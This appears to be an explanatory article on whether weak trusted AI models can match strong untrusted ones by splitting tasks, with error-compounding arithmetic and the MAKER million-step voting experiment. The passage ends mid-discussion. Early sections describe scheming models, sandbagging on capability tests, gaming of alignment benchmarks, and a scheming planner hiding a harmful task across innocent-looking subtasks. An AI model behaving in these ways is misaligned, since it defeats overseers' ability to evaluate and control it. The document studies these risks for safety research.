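# Can weak trusted AI models do the work of strong untrusted ones if the work is split up?

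## Trusted and untrusted models, and the proposal to split the work

In AI safety research, a *trusted model* is an AI model whose users are confident that it is not working against them. An *untrusted model* is one strong enough that its users cannot rule out hidden hostile aims. It may be exactly as helpful as it looks, but its users have no good way of knowing. They worry about *scheming*, which means pursuing hidden aims while pretending to cooperate. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and now write software, run experiments and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

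*Frontier models*, the most capable models existing at a given time, are useful but untrusted, while the models that people do trust are comparatively weak. One proposed solution is *decomposition*, which means cutting a large task into pieces small enough for a weak trusted model to manage, then joining the results. If this worked for the tasks that matter, people could get work as good as a strong model's without running one.

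Much of the work at issue is everyday engineering. Staff at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, make heavy use of an unreleased model to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A scheming model in that position could plant flaws in the code or the data. Concern about such uses led METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to run a pilot assessment of AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

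### Why trust goes with weakness

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris set out the reasoning in 2023, crediting the original point to Ryan Greenblatt. Good behaviour is poor evidence that a model isn't scheming, because a schemer would also behave well while it thought someone was watching. But scheming requires considerable ability, which is easier to measure. The model has to understand that it is an AI in training or in use, work out what its overseers check, and judge when to hold back and when to act. A model that cannot do these things is not scheming, though it may have other faults. A company can therefore test its models for these abilities and trust the ones that fail.

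A model's strategic reasoning and knowledge of its own situation tend to grow along with the abilities that make it useful, so sorting models by whether they could scheme comes close to sorting them by general capability. Shlegeris described the result as smart untrusted models and dumb trusted ones.

The argument is about what users can be confident of, so it does not require scheming to be likely. Shlegeris thought there was a less than 50% chance that scheming would become a notable problem before AI made human workers obsolete, but still considered it plausible enough to plan for. In this sense, a well-meaning model can be untrusted if it is so capable that users could not distinguish it from an equally capable schemer.

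Trust of this kind also covers only deliberate failure. A trusted model may misread its instructions, write faulty code or fall for a trick, but its users are confident that it will not fail on purpose when failure would do the most damage. That confidence is valuable when building large projects from small pieces of work, because ordinary mistakes don't target the places where checks are weakest, as a scheming model would.

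### What a capability test can and cannot show

Shlegeris suggested a multiple-choice quiz. Some questions would cover strategy for an AI that plans to turn on its overseers later, and others would cover the model's own circumstances, such as what share of the code it writes is read by a person before it runs. The testers would train the model on part of the quiz and score it on the rest. The training is meant to prevent *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Because every question has a known right answer, training pushes the model towards its best possible score, and Shlegeris expected that a model would find it very hard to hide an ability under that pressure. If the model still does badly in a single forward pass (one run through the network, with no room to write out its reasoning), it is very unlikely to be able to plan against its overseers in practice.

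A model with a low score is treated as trusted. A high score shows only that the model could scheme, but that is enough to leave it untrusted. How far a low score can be relied on depends on details that were unsettled in 2023, including which questions to ask and where to set the threshold. The argument's reliance on a single forward pass has held up least well, because many models now reason at length before they answer, and a model that cannot plan a deception in one pass may be able to spread the planning over many. Shlegeris conceded in discussion that the argument needs models without secret scratchpads. Much of the argument still holds where people can read the written reasoning.

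Another gap is that the quiz tests only whether a model can work out a deceptive strategy for itself. Human writing is full of deception, and a model might reproduce some of it without planning to deceive. This would probably be clumsier than planned deception and easier to catch.

Frontier models are hard to assess because they pass too many of the tests. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR could not establish a bound from these tasks. It relied instead on other evidence. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task, the results fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied a little more information.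 METR concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Once models pass most of the tests for an ability, developers rely on softer evidence that they lack it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a report from February 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, and its judgement that they could not yet automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. These evaluations measured skill at research and software,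 not scheming, but the same problem applies to tests of scheming because a test shows the limit of an ability only if the model fails it. Tests that weak models fail are easy to write, so it is still possible to get evidence that a weak model lacks an ability, while such evidence is becoming scarce for the strongest models.

### The same reasoning in 2026

Evaluators still rely heavily on incapacity when they judge frontier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, begins its case on misalignment (a model's having aims its developers did not intend) by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. It then considers how likely severe hidden misalignment is and how well safeguards would contain it. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE reports that the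 company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited limited capabilities, in that case those of Claude Opus 4, as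 a reason to think hidden misaligned reasoning was unlikely.

This argument requires only that a model be too weak to cause a catastrophe unnoticed, which is an easier standard to meet than Shlegeris's "too weak to scheme". A model can meet the easier standard and still be untrusted. Both arguments rely on what a model cannot do, so they stop being reassuring as models improve. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

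The alternative would be direct evidence about a model's aims. In September, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. With better methods, some strong models could become trusted, which would remove the main reason for splitting up their work.

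Without such methods, trusted models can only be roughly as capable as a model can get before scheming becomes feasible. Frontier models keep improving, so decomposition has to make up for a growing difference in capability. The limit need not be equally low for every skill. Competence at strategy and self-knowledge disqualifies a model, so developers might be able to train one that is very good at routine programming, for example, but still hopeless at planning a deception. How good trusted models can get depends largely on how far these abilities can be separated, which is an empirical question.

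### Where the proposal came from

The idea of getting strong results from limited parts predates the terms "trusted" and "untrusted". In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) imagined a time when AI systems can improve themselves without limit, nobody understands their inner workings, and commercial pressure makes people use them anyway. Drexler proposed using such a system to produce the most compact program that can still learn anything (MDL stands for minimum description length). Making the program this compact would remove its knowledge of the world. Developers would then teach separate copies one narrow field each, record what they taught, and reset the copies between tasks so that knowledge did not build up.

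A narrow specialist solves only part of a problem, so Drexler combined several. In his example, an engineering system has one program that talks and sketches with the user, another that turns the conversation into a formal specification, and others that generate designs, test them in simulation and keep a catalogue of the good ones. The design programs receive an essentially physical description of the task and don't need to deal with the user. Drexler mentioned in passing that splitting tasks into subtasks is a specialty of its own, and warned more plainly that safe components can form a risky system.

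Each of his components was to be superintelligent within its field and safe because it knew nothing else. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei introduced weak components in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They wanted to train a model on tasks too complex for a person to demonstrate or judge. In their method, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. They tested this on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using simple programs in place of the person.

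Each cycle makes the model stronger, so this method would eventually make a trusted model too capable to be trusted on the grounds that it is weak. The proposal to split work among trusted models uses only the middle step of the cycle, in which several weak experts together answer a question that none of them could answer alone. It omits the training that follows.

The research organisation Ought pursued the same idea under the name *factored cognition*, and tried it with groups of people as well as with language models. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into "many small and mostly independent tasks", and calls a program that describes how to break up a task a *recipe*. Ought wanted to make AI systems easier to supervise, since people can check a system's steps if they understand them, but can check only the answer of a system trained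 only on final results. Many kinds of work are hard to split into mostly independent tasks because each part depends on how the others turned out.

### Three ways to divide the labour

Decomposing a task involves two roles. The *planner* decides how to split the task, and may be a person, an ordinary program or a model. A *worker* is a model call that solves one subtask, usually given only the information that subtask needs. Three ways of assigning strong and trusted models to these roles matter here.

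In the all-trusted arrangement, trusted models do all the work. The planner is a trusted model, a person or a program, so no strong model takes part.

When a strong untrusted model plans the work and weaker trusted models carry it out, the planner may write only a small fraction of the text, but it decides what each worker does and how the results fit together. A scheming planner could in principle split a harmful task into many subtasks that each look innocent to the worker that receives them.

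When a trusted model plans the work and a strong untrusted model does parts of it, the strong model sees less of the whole task and has less control over it. But it still produces the pieces that the trusted models could not, and those are likely to be the hardest for trusted models and busy people to check.

Both mixed arrangements may be well worth having, and a substantial body of research on supervising untrusted models would apply to them. They reduce the strong model's share of the work, but only the all-trusted arrangement removes the strong model. An experiment in which a frontier model plans and small models carry out the plan may show that most of the labour is easy, but it does not show that the small models could have managed by themselves, because the planner may have done the hard part when it chose the split.

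One advantage of the all-trusted arrangement is its low price. Shlegeris described trusted models as extremely cheap, untrusted ones as fairly cheap, and people as an expensive source of trusted labour. A system can call a small model thousands of times, and ask it the same question repeatedly, when hiring people to do this would cost too much.

### What the all-trusted arrangement requires

For trusted models to take over a strong model's work entirely, four conditions have to hold together.

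The proposal works only if a suitable split exists and someone trusted can find it. Checking ten thousand invoices is easy to divide, but finding the idea behind a mathematical proof may not be. Even where a good split exists, finding it can take as much insight as solving the whole problem. If only a frontier model can find it, the strong, untrusted model is planning the work again.

Splitting up the work requires keeping errors under control. A task split into ten thousand pieces can go wrong at any of them, and weak models make more mistakes than strong ones. Repeated attempts and voting can help a great deal. In one experiment, they allowed small models to complete more than a million steps of a puzzle without an error. A *verifier*, which is anything that accepts or rejects a finished piece, can also help a great deal. It can be a test, a proof checker, a program, a model or a person.

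The pieces also have to fit back together. Every split creates *hand-offs*, in which one worker or planner passes instructions or results to another. A worker given only its own piece has no information about the assumptions made in the others, so the assembled product can fail even if each piece is correct on its own.

Finally, the combined system has to remain trustworthy. Users trust each part because tests show that it is too weak to scheme on its own, but the parts are combined to do what none of them can do alone. The closer the system comes to matching a frontier model, the less users can infer from the weakness of its parts about what the whole system could do.

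## How errors multiply along a chain of steps

Suppose that a task has *s* steps and that one wrong step ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* (the *step success rate*), and its errors on different steps are independent, the chance that the whole task comes out right is *p* multiplied by itself *s* times:

success rate = p^s

A model that is right on 99% of steps finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. When the steps differ in difficulty, the chance of finishing is still the product of the success rates of the individual steps.

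Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the law to calculate that a task can have ln *q* / ln *p* steps before the success rate drops below some level *q*. A model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps at *p* = 0.99 and 693 steps at *p* = 0.999. They concluded that gains that look tiny on short tests can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. The same arithmetic makes it harder to replace a strong model with a weak one. On a task of 500 steps, a model with *p* = 0.999 succeeds 61% of the time and a model with *p* = 0.99 succeeds 0.7% of the time, although their scores on a test of single steps would be almost the same.

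### The half-life model

Most real work does not divide into distinct steps of equal size, so applying the law requires another measure of length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measured a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR ran AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimated each agent's *50% time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

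Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of the results. An agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The agent's 50% time horizon *h* is then its half-life, and on a task of length *t*

success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

If a task consists of many small subtasks that all have to succeed, the multiplication law predicts that doubling the task's length squares its success rate. How finely the task is divided makes no difference. One 60-minute job, six 10-minute jobs, and a 20-minute job followed by forty 1-minute jobs all have the same chance of success.

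Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he did not run a formal statistical test. The model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR generally found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so agents were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies. People departed from the model more clearly. They succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, from which the model predicts 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may be better at fixing their own mistakes, although a mixture of more and less able people would produce a similar curve.

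### One task in 480 pieces

If a model has a half-life of one hour, an eight-hour task is eight half-lives long, so the model completes it with probability 0.5^8, or about 0.4%.

Under the half-life model, splitting the task does not by itself raise the chance of success. If the task is split into 480 one-minute pieces, each given to a separate worker, the success rate on one piece is 0.5^(1/60), about 0.9885. All 480 pieces have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.9885^480, again 0.4%. On average, between five and six pieces are wrong.

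For an even chance of success, the error rate per piece would have to fall from 1.15% to 0.14%, an eighth as high, and for a 90% chance to 0.022%, roughly a fiftieth. Either the workers have to do better on short pieces than the half-life model predicts, or something has to correct their errors. Splitting may make correction easier, because a one-minute piece is quick to repeat and put to a vote, and is often easier to check than a day's work.

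### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

The example assumes a constant failure rate, and the value of splitting depends heavily on that assumption. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the failure rate to rise or fall over time. Written in terms of the half-success length *h*, it is

success rate = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

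If the shape κ equals 1, this is Ord's model, in which the failure rate is constant. The rate falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord writes that the consistency of this result persuaded him that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

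If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, splitting the task makes failure more likely, because each new worker starts in the period when the failure rate is highest. The table applies the formula to the eight-hour task, still with a 50% success rate at one hour. It assumes that each piece behaves like the first minute of a task.

| Shape κ | Eight hours in one go | 480 separate one-minute pieces |
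|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (failure rate falls) | 9% | less than one in a trillion |
| 1 (constant) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 (failure rate rises) | less than one in a million | 49% |

The data behind Hamilton's estimate cannot show which row is right, because each of METR's tasks has only one length and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate per minute, high for hard tasks and low for easy ones. At moderate lengths, agents already fail nearly all the hard tasks, so making tasks longer reduces the average success rate only as fast as it reduces success on the easy ones. The failure rate then appears to fall in the combined curve, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

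*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a Weibull fit with κ below 1 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs help distinguish these cases because they show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, the differences are large. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to account for these differences, Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate, and the estimates for several frontier models pointed to a rising one. That interpretation relies on several unverified assumptions. One is that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps set as a short task, but Zhao's experiments found a case where they were harder.

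Measurements are also weakest for very short pieces. The Weibull curve and METR's usual curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% time horizon only a twentieth as long. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every range of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, but its whole suite had around 230. The figure of 0.9885 in the example therefore comes from the half-life model, and nobody has measured it.

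Weak models may also make occasional careless errors on even the simplest tasks. METR (2026) noted that language models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and for that reason it capped the success rate at 99.5% in one of the curves it compared. If such a cap applied to one-minute pieces, all 480 would be correct only 9% of the time.

### What a long context does to the step success rate

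Experiments that score every step can show directly whether *p* stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a hundred common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within its first 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

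To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Language models learn in training to continue text plausibly, so they tend to follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

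Larger models handled long tasks better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history contained no errors, but they were still prone to self-conditioning. Models trained to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning is an awkward remedy for trusted models, however, because they are easiest to trust when they do not reason at length. Another remedy, which suits any model, is to show it only the most recent turns. This improved performance considerably, but it worked here because the next turn required only the latest total. A shorter history makes further mistakes less likely but does not correct a total that is already wrong.

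The running total is an artificial task. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of these failures resembled self-conditioning, but acknowledged that such judgements are subjective.

Errors may build up within a single answer as well, before any mistake is visible. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace them to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text. In their account, attention is always slightly off, the small deviations add up over a long text, and the model produces a wrong symbol once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r*, and the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With two directions it reduces to

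accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where *c* is the length of the task. Accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then drops. Raju and Netrapalli compared the general formula with the results of three models on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in almost every case, whereas the simple multiplication law fitted poorly. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, which followed the curve only when the prompt prescribed a particular procedure.

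On a curve of this shape, splitting a task helps even without error correction. Under the two-direction formula, if a model completes a task 50% of the time, it completes each half of that task about 94% of the time, and both halves 88% of the time if their errors are independent. The way a piece is presented can matter too. When prompted to label each digit with its place before multiplying, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with a plain prompt.

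Zhao's experiments come closest to testing the effect of splitting alone. The task was a chain of small calculations, each multiplying the previous result by one listed number and adding another. Zhao ran the small model Qwen3-8B on 100 such chains, eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read). With another model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain was extended from 48 steps to 96.

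In a further experiment, Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate returned to about its level on short chains. Someone using this method on real work would first have to make sure the intermediate result was correct.

Unrelated tasks can interfere with one another in a similar way. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three when asked separately, then put several of them into one prompt. On a set of graduate-level science questions, every model they tested lost more accuracy than its error rates on the separate questions would predict. Even Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions in a prompt.

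The models reasoned less about each question, even though nearly all their answers fitted comfortably within the length limit. With *n* questions in the prompt, the reasoning per question shrank to roughly *n*^−0.54 of its normal length, taking the median across models and datasets, or 29% for ten questions. Accuracy held up on questions that needed little thought and fell most on those that needed long reasoning. Smaller models tended to lose more. In a test with six randomly grouped science questions per prompt, which were not selected for being ones the models could already answer, the accuracy of one model with 7 billion parameters fell from 49% to 24%, while Claude Opus 5 lost less than a percentage point.

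Weak models thus gain more than strong ones from receiving one small piece at a time. But this can't raise their success rate on a piece above what they already achieve on that piece in isolation. In the example of 480 pieces, separate short contexts could keep *p* from falling below 0.9885 as the work goes on, but the chance of getting every piece right would still be 0.4%.

### Errors that do no harm

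The multiplication law also assumes that every error is fatal. In practice, an agent may notice a mistake and fix it, or reach the goal by another route. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examines 1,828 recorded runs of multi-model systems for such cases, across nine combinations of system and benchmark that include mathematics, web research and programming. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked local errors that had not decided the outcome by themselves. Two people checked a sample, and both accepted 64 of the 73 errors they reviewed. They also found 21 that the judge had missed.

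Such errors occurred in 54.3% of the successful runs and 75.2% of the failed ones. The judge sorted all 3,044 errors by what happened next.

| What happened to the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The same agent corrected it | 20.3% |
| The same agent found a way round it | 14.3% |
| The planner or manager changed course | 9.8% |
| Another worker repaired it | 1.4% |
| It remained and passed into later work | 17.6% |
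| Trivial cases, such as simple retries or errors with no effect | 36.6% |

Agents mostly recovered from errors by themselves, and workers rarely fixed each other's errors. Splitting a task among many workers therefore does not by itself make them correct each other much. The manager's share of the corrections matters when all the models are trusted, because there is no strong model to redirect the work.

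These shares don't measure the chance that an agent recovers from an arbitrary error, because they leave out decisive errors. Most of the recorded runs, 1,570 of them, ended in failure. Some supposedly minor errors also turned out to matter. Huang and colleagues restarted runs at the point of an error, once with the error left in and once with it corrected. In four of seven combinations, correcting the error rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more of the failed runs than restarting with the error left in. The other three showed no clear benefit.

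Recovery is easy to add to the basic law. Let *c* now stand for the chance that something repairs a wrong step before it does any damage. A step then turns out well if it was right at first, or if it was wrong and was repaired:

success rate = (p + (1 − p)·c)^s

For the 480 pieces, repairing half of the errors raises the success rate from 0.4% to 6%, repairing 90% raises it to 58%, and repairing 99% raises it to 95%. Repairing 90% of the errors has almost the same effect as making the task ten times shorter. The formula treats all steps alike, but real errors are often concentrated in a few difficult steps, where repairs are less likely to work.

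Attempts at repair can also spoil work that was correct. Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their running totals and found that some models made new arithmetic mistakes while doing so. In one of the systems that Huang and colleagues restarted, 98% of successful runs still succeeded with the error left in, but only 92% did after the correction. If the repair process ruins a correct step with probability *d*, the success rate per step becomes

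p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·c

If it repairs 90% of wrong pieces but also ruins 1% of correct ones, the success rate for the 480 pieces drops from 58% to 0.5%, hardly better than with no repairs. Almost 99% of the pieces were already correct, so ruining 1% of them introduces nearly as many errors as the repairs remove.

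## Voting on every step: the million-step experiment

In voting, several workers attempt the same piece separately, an ordinary program counts their answers, and the work continues from the winning answer. Unlike a repair process, voting does not alter answers that may already be right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to take a small model through 1,048,575 consecutive moves of a puzzle without a mistake. The researchers, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, call their system MAKER.

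### One move per worker

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so every extra disk roughly doubles the length. Meyerson and colleagues write that leading reasoning models had a high success rate with five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but that it dropped sharply to zero with more disks.

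MAKER gives each move to a new worker with no record of earlier calls. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of all the disks and a short strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The worker replies with its move and the resulting position, which the next worker will need. Writing out the position adds an opportunity for error that a model solving the whole puzzle in one answer does not face, since that model has to list only the moves.

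For each move, the program collects answers until one leads every rival by *k* votes, called the *voting margin*. With *k* = 3, an answer can win by 3 votes to 0 or 4 to 1. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the position match exactly.

Before counting votes, the program discards answers that exceed 750 tokens or break the required format, a practice that Meyerson and colleagues call *red-flagging*. A formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too, so MAKER discards the answer, although developers often try to repair such answers to avoid paying for another. The format check in the published code also rejects any position in which a disk is missing or appears twice, but it does not check whether the move is legal.

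### Why a small margin is enough

Suppose a worker gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. This is the worst case, because differing wrong answers are less likely to build up a lead. Each vote raises the right answer's lead by one with probability *p* and lowers it by one with probability 1 − *p*, and voting ends when the lead reaches *k* or −*k*. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one has none left.

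The result follows from a symmetry. Swapping the right and wrong votes turns any sequence that the right answer wins into one that it loses. The winning sequence contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Therefore

chance of deciding a step correctly = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If *p* is above one half, a large enough margin brings this as close to certainty as anyone wants. For a task of *s* steps with one step per worker and independent errors,

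success rate = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Solving for *k* gives the smallest margin that reaches a target success rate *t*:

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up

Meyerson and colleagues took the stopping rule from the sequential probability ratio test, the statistician Abraham Wald's method for deciding between two hypotheses. The tester keeps sampling until the evidence favours one hypothesis by a fixed ratio, which on average takes fewer samples than any other test with the same error rates. Under this rule, a step needs only *k* votes if all the workers agree, and more if they disagree.

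The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), another result from gambler's ruin. The table applies both formulas to a million-step task with a target of 95%.

| Step success rate *p* | Margin *k* needed | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 210 |
| 0.51 | 420 | 21,000 |

A worker with *p* = 0.9 makes a hundred times as many errors as one with *p* = 0.999, but needs only about three times as many votes. This favors weak models, which usually cost much less per call. The cost becomes prohibitive only as *p* approaches one half.

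The margin *k* grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*. Each additional vote of margin divides the error rate per step by about *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 at *p* = 0.99, so the task can be about 99 times as long. At *p* = 0.999, going from a million steps to a billion raises *k* only from 3 to 4. The total number of votes is the number of steps multiplied by the votes per step, so it grows roughly as *s* times log *s*. If workers vote on the same step simultaneously, the running time grows only in proportion to *s*.

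Larger pieces are harder to vote on. A worker that carries out *m* steps gets them all right with probability p^m, so two answers match less often as *m* grows. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that giving each worker *m* steps multiplies the cost of the task by 1/p^(m−1), which is exponential in *m*. At *p* = 0.99, the cost rises by about 9% with 10 steps per worker, to 2.7 times as much with 100, and to about 23,000 times as much with 1,000. These figures don't account for *k* being slightly smaller.

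One step per worker is the cheapest choice under this formula, but moderately larger pieces cost little more if *p* is high. At *p* = 0.999, 100 steps per worker would add only about 10% to the cost. The real increase could be larger, because the calculation includes only one wrong sequence competing with the right one and assumes that *p* stays constant within a call. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy declines as a model works through a long task. The increase could also be smaller, because the formula treats cost as proportional to the number of steps, which leaves out the cost of rereading the prompt for every worker.

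### The 480 pieces with voting

The same formula applies to the eight-hour task split into 480 pieces, where *p* was 0.9885. A margin of one means accepting the first answer. The last column of the table uses the less favourable assumption that the failure rate is highest at the start of each piece (κ = 0.6), which lowers *p* to about 0.942.

| Margin *k* | Success at *p* = 0.9885 | Success at *p* = 0.942 |
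|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | less than one in a trillion |
| 2 | 94% | 17% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 99% |

At *p* = 0.9885, a margin of two takes about 980 calls and a margin of three about 1,470, compared with 480 calls without voting. A margin of two thus makes success probable for about twice the work, whereas failure is almost certain without voting. Voting with *k* = 2 still gives a wrong answer on about one piece in 7,400, including cases where later votes overturn a right first answer.

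The last column also shows that uncertainty about the first minute of a task matters much less once workers can vote. Without voting, the two assumptions give success rates that differ by a factor of billions, but raising the winning margin by one or two votes makes up for the difference.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent and the program can tell which answers agree. Even a programming task that takes a minute rarely has one right answer. Two workers may write correct functions that share no lines, and an exact-match check would count them as different answers.

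### Choosing a model and running the puzzle

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested a range of models on randomly chosen moves. They knew each correct move, so they could measure *p* directly. They then used error rates, prices and average answer length to project the cost of solving the whole puzzle with a 95% chance of success.

The small models without special training in reasoning made errors about as often as more advanced reasoning models. Among the proprietary models, o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest errors per move, and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token. But gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole puzzle, because it combined a low price with few errors. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B was cheaper still, but the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the other model's host, which mattered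 for a run of millions of calls.

The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than gpt-4.1-mini even if they had never made an error and needed only one call per move. For work like this, a strong model's extra ability adds little, because the weak model is already right almost every time and voting corrects its remaining errors.

The error rate per move also stayed roughly the same as the researchers added disks. A puzzle with 20 disks takes many more moves than one with 10, but each move is hardly any more difficult. If the error rate had risen, a margin chosen from short trials might have been too small for the full puzzle.

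The formulas also assume that errors are independent. To check this, the researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. This is encouraging but weak evidence of independence, because at an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run would have contained only about ten errors, too few to reveal a handful of unusual moves on which the model often fails.

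For the full puzzle, the formula gave *k* = 3, so MAKER needed at least three answers for each move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The model produced the first answer at temperature 0, a setting that makes it choose the most probable text, and later answers at 0.1, which adds a little randomness.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. After three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so later rounds added almost nothing to the cost. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to receive three votes, would also have picked the right answer every time.

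A single error-free run of this length suggests that the error rate after voting was below about three in a million, since a higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. The run shows that voting can support a million-step task, but it doesn't test the formula's more extreme predictions. At *p* = 0.999, for example, the formula predicts an error rate of about one in a billion, which would take many more runs to confirm.

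### Errors that recur on the same move

The vote on step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. Disk 13 was alone on one peg. Another peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, which the prompt listed from bottom to top. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model read the list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

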